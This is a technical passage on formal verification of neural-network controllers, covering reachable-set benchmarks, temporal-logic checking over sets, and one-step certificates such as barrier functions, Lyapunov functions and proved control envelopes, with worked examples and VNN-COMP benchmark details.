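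CartPole is difficult because it has 500 control steps. If each step made the enclosure 1% too wide and these errors multiplied, the enclosure would be 1.6 times the correct width after the 50 steps of cruise control, but 145 times the correct width after 500. The CartPole property also requires the final values to be within 0.001 of zero.

All these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs (12) and sends the most outputs to its plant (six).

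The verdicts of the four tools have hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in speed, after JuliaReach's developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 s to 66 s for the TORA property in the table, and from 40 minutes to 14 for one double pendulum property.

### The docking speed limit

Spacecraft docking is the only AINNCS benchmark with a nonlinear specification, and no tool has verified it for the full initial set. For 40 s, the approaching spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054·distance. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the unsafe set has a curved boundary and the half-space test above does not apply directly.

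JuliaReach's test compares the highest speed in an enclosure with the lowest limit, ignoring which speeds occur at which distances. The limit is 0.508 at the far corner of the initial set and 0.403 at the near corner, so a speed of 0.45 is allowed only at the far corner. If one enclosure contains a fast, distant spacecraft and a slow, near one, the test compares the first spacecraft's speed with the second's limit and can fail even though neither breaks the rule.

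JuliaReach's partial proof covers half the range of starting velocities, which leaves out the hardest cases. The highest starting speed in the reduced range is 0.14·√2, or about 0.198. The speed limit is never below 0.2, so these spacecraft start within it at any distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear specification. CORA's result points to a second cause, since its simulated runs looked stable but the reachable set it computed "explodes over time". An enclosure that grows this way would also fail to prove a linear speed limit.

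### Signal temporal logic over sets

A tool can check an STL formula for all runs at once by evaluating it on sets, starting with the predicates. A predicate is true if every state in the enclosure satisfies it, false if none does, and undetermined otherwise.

The third value then passes through the formula. "False and undetermined" is false, and "true or undetermined" is true, because the undetermined part cannot change the result. "True and undetermined" stays undetermined. "Always" works like a long "and" over time, and "eventually" works like a long "or".

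"False" here means that every run violates the formula, which is a stronger claim than "false" makes in the benchmark verdicts. If some runs satisfy the formula and others violate it, the result is undetermined, and refuting the property still requires a single enclosed run.

The result can be undetermined even when the reachable sets are exact. In the earlier example with the goal [0.2, 0.4], the exact sets are [0.4, 1], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.25]. The sequence 0.5, 0.45, 0.15 has one state in each set, in order, and never enters the goal. The loop cannot produce this sequence, because 0.5 leads to 0.25, but the sets do not show which state leads to which.

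### Reachset temporal logic

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, translate STL into a logic about sets, called reachset temporal logic. Its basic statement is A(p), which means that every state in the current set satisfies p. The translation divides time into steps of a fixed length and produces a combination of such statements about particular sets. For example, with a step of 1 s, "eventually[0,2] p" becomes

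A(p) at 0 s, or in (0, 1), or at 1 s, or in (1, 2), or at 2 s.

Each part is an inclusion test on one computed set. The formula therefore requires all runs to satisfy p at a common time.

The translation handles "or" more precisely than the three-valued method. Suppose the current set is [−0.5, 0.5] and the formula is "x < 0.1 or x > −0.1", which is true of every number. Both predicates are undetermined on this set, so the three-valued method leaves the formula undetermined. Reachset temporal logic puts the "or" inside a single statement, A(x < 0.1 or x > −0.1), which is true.

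The step length must divide all the time bounds in the formula and fit the times of the computed sets. For formulas that refer only to whole steps, the translation adds no imprecision to that of the sets. For general STL, the translation is still sound, so a successful check proves the formula, but the check may fail even when the formula is true.

Roehm and colleagues tested the method on an automated car that must keep its speed at 10 or more until it has crossed a junction:

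(speed ≥ 10) until[0,2] (position ≥ 10)

Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 s, and checking the formula on them took another 0.15 s. In this example, checking a formula with a temporal operator took little longer than a safety check.

### Unknown and not yet known

Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, add a fourth value, "inconclusive", which means that the tool has not yet computed the necessary sets. "Unknown" still means that the computed set contains both satisfying and violating states. With this distinction, a tool can check the formula while it computes the reachable sets and stop as soon as the verdict is certain.

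In the introductory example, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1. The requirement is "eventually[0,5] x > 1". The result is still inconclusive when the tool has computed the reachable set for the first second. The slowest run passes 1 at about 1.67 s, so once the tool has computed up to 1.8 s, it can verify the formula without computing the rest of the 5 s.

The method was also tried on a bouncing ball that starts at a height h of about 1 and first hits the ground after about 0.5 s. Its downward motion is written v < 0. Lercher and Althoff compared their verdicts with those of reachset temporal logic:

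| Requirement | Formula's horizon | Computed time | Four-valued verdict | Reachset temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eventually[0.2,∞) h < 0.5 | Unlimited | 0.4 s | True | Not applicable |
| eventually[0,1] (h < 0.1 and always[0,2] h < 0.3) | 3 s | 1.3 s | False | False |
| eventually[0,0.1] (v < 0 until[0,1] h < 0.01) | 1.1 s | 0.6 s | Unknown | False |

The last requirement is actually true. Reachset temporal logic returns "false" whenever its proof fails, so a "false" result does not refute a property. The four-valued method returned "unknown", which indicates that the user should refine the sets, and it proved the requirement after reducing the time step from 0.01 s to 0.002 s.

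Refining every set wastes computation if only a few make the result undetermined. Besset and colleagues attach a marker to each undetermined value and carry it through the formula. If the final result is undetermined, the markers identify the sets responsible, and the tool recomputes only those. The markers also show when the result is undetermined because a computation ended too early. Besset and colleagues demonstrated the method on a nonlinear oscillator.

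Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, use the four-valued method as the last stage of a design process. They first search for parameters that satisfy a formula on sampled runs, and then check the formula on reachable sets to cover all starting states and times. One of their systems is a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a conventional controller. Unlike the AINNCS quadrotor property, its requirement leaves no doubt about timing:

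always[1,5] (h ≥ 0.9) and always[0,5] (h ≤ 1.4) and always[3,5] (|vertical speed| ≤ 0.1)

### Intervals of robustness

Interval STL uses numerical margins instead of three truth values. It computes the lowest and highest robustness of each predicate over an enclosure and applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to both ends. Every run satisfies the formula if the lower end of the final interval is positive, and every run violates it if the upper end is negative. If the interval contains zero, the result is inconclusive.

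For the small loop and the predicate x < 0.6, the robustness is 0.6 − x. The exact reachable sets give these intervals:

| Step | State | Robustness of x < 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−0.4, 1.6] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.1, 1.1] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [0.35, 0.85] |

For "Eventually[0,2] x < 0.6", taking the larger values gives a margin in [0.35, 1.6], so the formula holds with a margin of at least 0.35. For "Always[0,2] x < 0.6", taking the smaller values gives [−0.4, 0.85], which contains zero, so the result is undecided. Starting at x = 1 does violate this formula, but an enclosure alone doesn't show that any real run starts at or passes through that point.

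### Turning the formula into a network

For neural controllers there is another option, because ReLU neurons can compute the minimum and maximum:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)
min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If the predicates are linear, the robustness of an STL formula over a fixed number of samples is therefore the output of a ReLU network, which an engineer can attach to the unrolled loop. If the plant is linear or is itself a ReLU network, the result is one large network that maps the starting state to the robustness of the run. The temporal property then becomes a query about a single pass through this network, namely whether any state in the initial set can produce a negative output.

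This approach follows each starting state separately, so it does not require a common arrival time. In the example with the initial set [0.4, 1] and the goal [0.2, 0.4], the lowest output is exactly 0. It occurs for the starts 0.4 and 0.8, which touch the goal's edge. Since the edge belongs to the goal, the property holds, and a solver can prove it without anyone splitting the initial set by hand.

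As with any unrolled query, the result covers only the sampled times, and the network must contain one copy of the controller per control step. A plant whose dynamics include sines or a nonlinear differential equation also needs a ReLU approximation with a proven error bound.

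## Reducing a closed-loop property to one-step conditions on the network

A single-pass tool, which examines only one evaluation of the network, can help prove that a property holds forever. This requires a condition on one control step that implies the property for all time. The solver checks the condition, and a mathematical proof outside the query extends it to every later step.

### Induction on the small loop

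For the small loop with g = 0.5, the condition is

for every x in [−1, 1], x + 0.5·N(x) is in [−1, 1].

If this is true, a loop that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. The proof is by induction: the first state is in the interval by assumption, and whenever one state is in it, the condition puts the next one there too. The query describes a violation and, apart from its version line, looks like this:

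```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [1,1])
  (declare-output U real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (or
  (< (+ X[0,0] (* 0.5 U[0,0])) -1.0)
  (> (+ X[0,0] (* 0.5 U[0,0])) 1.0)))
```

The answer is "unsat" because the next state is 0.5·x. With 3 in place of 0.5, the answer is "sat", since X = 1, for example, leads to −2. This query covers every step with a single copy of the network, whereas the unrolled query needed three copies to cover three steps.

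An inductive invariant is a set that contains the initial set, lies inside the permitted set, and passes this one-step test. Zhou and Tripakis use such invariants for neural controllers in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023). The permitted set often fails the test, even when the property holds. Suppose g = 1.5, so that each step multiplies the state by −0.5. A loop that starts in [0, 0.5] always stays in the permitted set [−0.3, 1], but that set is not invariant, because 1 leads to −0.5. The smaller set [−0.25, 0.5] is an inductive invariant, so it proves the property.

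### Barrier, Lyapunov and reach-while-avoid functions

A certificate function, which assigns a number to each state, can replace an explicitly named set. In the table, x⁺ is the state after one control step, G is the goal and ε is a positive constant. In continuous time, the rate of change of a certificate B is dB/dt = ∇B(x)·f(x, N(x)), where ∇B is the gradient of B. If there are disturbances, the conditions must hold for all of them.

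| Certificate | Required values | Discrete time | Continuous time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set | If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0 | dB/dt ≤ −λ·B(x) for some constant λ | Safety forever |
| Lyapunov function V | V(0) = 0, V > 0 elsewhere | V(x⁺) < V(x) unless x = 0 | dV/dt < 0 unless x = 0 | The state converges to 0 |
| Reach-while-avoid function W | W ≤ 0 on the initial set, W > 0 on the unsafe set, W bounded below | If W(x) ≤ 0 and x ∉ G, then W(x⁺) ≤ W(x) − ε | Under the same conditions, dW/dt ≤ −ε | The state reaches G and avoids the unsafe set until then |

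The set where B ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant. A Lyapunov function V usually satisfies its conditions only in some region around the target state. The proof then covers a sublevel set (all states with V below some value c) that lies inside the region. In discrete time, one must also check that no step leaves the region.

The function |x| − 1 is a barrier function for the small loop whenever g is between 0 and 2. But when g = 2, |x| is not a Lyapunov function, because the state alternates between 1 and −1 and never gets closer to zero.

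For the reach-while-avoid property, let g = 0.5, let the goal be [−0.2, 0.2], and let all states outside [−1, 1] be unsafe. Each step from outside the goal reduces W(x) = |x| − 1 by more than 0.1. Because W starts at 0 or below and stays above −0.8 until the loop reaches the goal, the loop must arrive by step 8. It actually arrives by step 3. The function log₂|x| falls by exactly 1 per step and gives the correct bound of 3 steps, but a ReLU network cannot represent a logarithm exactly.

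The continuous-time conditions assume continuous feedback, so a proof that uses them does not carry over to a sample-and-hold controller. For the plant dx/dt = u with u = −x, the function B(x) = x² − 1 changes at the rate −2x², which is never positive. This proves that [−1, 1] is invariant under continuous feedback, but the state can leave the interval if the control period is 3 s.

### Moving the plant and the certificate into the model file

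Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train networks that act as safety certificates. Safety means h(x) ≤ 0 for a given function h. The ideal certificate V(x) is the highest value that h takes on the run from x, so V(x) ≤ 0 means that the run is safe forever. A trained network only approximates this function, so they verify two conditions:

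- If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0.

Each condition compares two functions of the same state, but a standard query has one network, so Yang and colleagues combine the functions into one network with two outputs. For the second condition, the outputs are V(x) and V(x⁺), and the network contains the controller, the plant and two copies of V.

In the small loop, V(x) = |x| − 1 can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, so the combined network is also a ReLU network. If the states under consideration lie between −2 and 2, the query fits into VNN-LIB 1.0:

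```
(assert (>= X_0 -2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 2.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
(assert (> Y_1 0.0))
```

The text is the same for every gain because the gain is now in the model file. The answer is "unsat" for g = 0.5 and "sat" for g = 3.

Yang and colleagues solve these queries by mixed-integer linear programming, in which a binary variable indicates whether a neuron is active. The method requires h, the plant and the controller to be piecewise linear. It does not allow strict inequalities, so they replace y₂ > 0 with y₂ ≥ 0, which can produce a false counterexample on the boundary. For example, with g = 2, the state 1 leads to −1, so both outputs are 0 and the solver reports a violation even though [−1, 1] is invariant.

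### The two certificate benchmarks at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP 2025 had two benchmarks of this kind, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, and both returned in 2026.

| | LSNC-ReLU | cersyve |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | Yang and colleagues' two safety conditions |
| Systems | One quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | Nine control tasks |
| State variables | 6 | 2 to 6 |
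| Parameters | 275 | About 1,000 to 4,000 |
| States covered by a query | A random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ | The entire bounded state space |
| Track in 2025 | Extended | Regular |
| Size in 2026 | 1 network, 80 queries | 12 networks, 12 queries |

The cersyve files already contain the plant, the constraint and the controller. Each task has one certificate from initial training and another from after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues expect the initial certificates to violate the conditions, so the benchmark tests both whether a verifier can find counterexamples and whether it can prove that none exist.

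In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's equations replaces them, which removes the sines and cosines. A proof then applies only to this approximation. Proving stability also takes more than one ring, because the rings together have to cover the sublevel set. If they leave out a small region around the target, the proof shows only that the drone reaches that region.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on every benchmark in the regular track, including cersyve, when the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples. It scored 1,600 points, the maximum for 16 benchmarks that each give the best tool 100 points. This score does not show how many of the cersyve queries it answered. The tool's developers also report that a new technique cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

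These queries have short time limits, averaging about 90 s for cersyve and 27 s for LSNC-ReLU, based on the total budgets that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026.

### Deriving the condition from a proved control envelope

Engineers have already proved safe control rules for many systems, and such a proof can replace the search for a certificate. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a rule that states which commands are permitted in each state. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving properties of programs that contain differential equations. The method has four steps:

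1. Prove in this logic that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The proof uses an inductive invariant.
2. Derive a monitor from the envelope with a method called ModelPlex. The monitor is a formula that is true if a given command is permitted in a given state.
3. Search for a state in the invariant where the network's command violates the monitor.
4. If no such state exists, conclude that the loop with the network is safe forever. Teuber and colleagues prove this implication as a theorem.

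Their main example is a simplified cruise controller. The lead car drives at constant speed, p is the distance to it, and v is the rate at which this distance changes, so v is negative when the car is catching up. Teuber and colleagues mix two sign conventions for the command u. Here, a positive u means braking, which increases v. With a maximum braking rate of B = 100, the invariant is

p > 0 and 2·B·p ≥ v².

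The second part means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The requirement p > 0 alone would not be inductive, because it does not limit the speed.

The network may take up to T = 0.1 s to issue its next command. Suppose p = 10 and v = −40. The car needs a distance of 40²/200 = 8 to stop approaching, so this state is in the invariant. If the network commands u = 0, the distance after 0.1 s is 6, but the car still needs 8. With u = 100, the distance is 6.5 and v is −30, so the car needs only 4.5. The monitor permits commands above about 47 in this state. It also accounts for the car's distance at times between readings, because the proof covers the differential equations and any control period up to 0.1 s.

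The resulting query contains squares and products of the state and the command, as well as nested "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed form. Teuber and colleagues' tool N³V approximates the curved boundaries with straight pieces and passes linear queries to the verifier nnenum. It then checks each suspected violation against the exact formula. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, meaning it can in principle decide every such query.

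N³V took 47 to 300 s on the cruise controllers. A network with four layers of 64 neurons gave forbidden commands for about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where N³V had found violations. After two rounds, N³V certified the network everywhere except at distances up to 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake can take over.

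They also ran reachability tools on 0.009% of the states that N³V had certified. NNV took 711 s to prove safety over a horizon of 0.1 s, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR returned "unknown". N³V took 124 s to prove safety for all the certified states over an unlimited horizon. The comparison favours N³V, because the other tools are designed for small initial sets. CORA and JuliaReach both verified the ARCH-COMP cruise-control benchmark, which has such a set.

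### Collision avoidance and an airship

Teuber and colleagues also checked the VerticalCAS networks against a published control envelope, for intruders in level flight. The queries covered altitude differences up to 8,000 ft, climb rates up to 100 ft/s, and times of 6 to 40 s until the loss of horizontal separation. The queries left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
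|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – |
| The six "climb" and "descend" advisories | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one counterexample, the system issues a climb advisory and then reverses it to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The two "safe" results do not show that the whole loop is safe, because the system switches to another network as soon as the advisory changes.

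This does not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that no collision is possible with a level intruder. Their proof starts from encounters at 40 s with no active advisory, while the one-step condition covers every state in the invariant, with any previous advisory. The system may never reach the dangerous states from the proof's starting states.

A third case study shows what testing can miss. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. It completed 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. These commands lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which are very rare when the wind is random.

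### Vehicle and the car in a crosswind

An interactive theorem prover is a program in which people write proofs that a computer checks. Such provers are well suited to induction over time but struggle with large networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a tool that connects a prover to a network verifier. They divide the proof into three statements:

1. Any controller with a certain property keeps the system safe. The user proves this in the theorem prover Agda.
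2. Any network that satisfies a corresponding condition on its scaled inputs and outputs gives a controller with that property. Vehicle derives this condition from the user's specification.
3. The trained network satisfies the condition. The verifier Marabou checks this.

In the case study, a car drives along a road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre line. At each time step the crosswind changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the current measurement s and the previous one r, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c(s, r). Its required property is

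if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25.

A short calculation explains these numbers. Without a new command or a change in the wind, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, so its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. Adding the command and writing the positions in terms of measurements gives

next position = [c(s, r) + 2s − r] + measurement errors + change in wind.

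The bracket is smaller than 1.25, the errors contribute at most 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind contributes at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the car stays on the road. The next measurement is below 3.25, so the property applies again at the next step. The command r − 2s would make the bracket zero, and the network's output may differ from it by any amount less than 1.25.

The network receives each measurement s scaled as (s + 4)/8. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled measurements and y is the output, the required condition becomes 2.75 < y + 16·x₀ − 8·x₁ < 5.25, with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle generates two Marabou queries, one for outputs too low and one for outputs too high. The user writes only the condition in physical units, which avoids the scaling mistakes described earlier.

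After a successful check, Vehicle exports the property to Agda and stores a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou checks the new file.

Agda does not check Marabou's result, so the proof depends on trusting both Vehicle and Marabou. Vehicle also cannot mix "for all" with "there exists", and it accepts only linear conditions, which rules out the polynomial conditions in Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller. Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy example, and its model gives the car's position only once per time step.

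### What the reduction costs

Someone has to find the certificate, and this is often the hardest part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, a 2025 paper, describes a common approach in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier either proves it or returns a counterexample for further training. The software tool FOSSIL works this way. Yang and colleagues name three obstacles:

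- Counterexamples become rare in high-dimensional state spaces, but a single one invalidates the certificate.
- Training on counterexamples shrinks the certified region, which sometimes disappears completely.
- The verification time grows quickly with the number of state variables. A fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours.

Using techniques that address all three, they obtained verified certificates for all nine cersyve tasks. Teuber and colleagues avoid the search by reusing an existing envelope. This works only for systems that already have one, and a network can violate the envelope and still be safe.

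The closed-loop property may still hold when a one-step condition fails. Yang and colleagues' two conditions are sufficient for every run from a region to be safe, but under their definition of such a region they are not necessary, although the paper says they are. In the small loop with g = 0.5, for example, every run from [0.9, 1] stays in [−1, 1] forever but leaves [0.9, 1] after one step. A counterexample to a one-step condition is therefore a reason to try another certificate, retrain the network, or check whether the loop can reach the counterexample state.

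Deadlines need an extra state variable. Suppose the small loop has a control period of 0.5 s and must be in [−0.2, 0.2] after 2 s. One can add a clock t that increases by 0.5 at each step and use the condition

|x| ≤ 1 − 0.4·t.

At t = 0 this condition allows every state in [−1, 1], and at t = 2 it allows exactly the goal states. Each step up to t = 2 preserves the condition, because half of 1 − 0.4·t is at most 1 − 0.4·(t + 0.5) as long as t ≤ 1.5. The verifier now has one more input, and the certificate has to describe how far the state should have progressed by each time.

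Roy and colleagues object to merged model files, and their objection also applies to a file that combines the controller with the plant and certificate, because that file is not the one deployed. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the controller and certificate can stay in separate files, with a second copy of the certificate for the next state. Teuber and colleagues and Daggitt and colleagues also leave the plant out of the model file, because its equations enter through the proof.

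### Comparison with unrolling and reachable sets

| | Unrolling | Reachable sets | One-step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed number of steps | Finite time | Unlimited |
| Starting states | The initial set | The initial set, often split into pieces | Every state in the certified region |
| Properties | Any combination of conditions on the listed steps | Safety, containment, reaching and STL formulas | Safety and invariance; convergence or reaching with a suitable function |
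| Between readings | Not covered | Covered by sets for whole time intervals | Covered only if the proof includes the continuous motion |
| Extra input from the user | None | Settings such as step size and splitting | A certificate or a proved envelope |
| Typical failure | The solver runs out of time | The enclosure is too wide | The condition fails at a state that the loop may never reach |

Unlike a one-step query, an unrolled query that returns "sat" gives an actual run of the modelled loop that violates the property, apart from rounding errors.

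A proof can also combine reachable sets with one-step conditions. In the small loop with g = 0.5 and a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, the reachable set from [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.25, 0.25] after four steps. That interval is invariant, because halving a state in it and adding the disturbance gives a value between −0.225 and 0.225. Every run therefore enters the interval by step 4 and stays there. The same combination could prove the strictest reading of the quadrotor requirement, that the drone enters its altitude range by 5 s and never leaves it. This would require finding an invariant set over all twelve state variables that contains the reachable set at 5 s.
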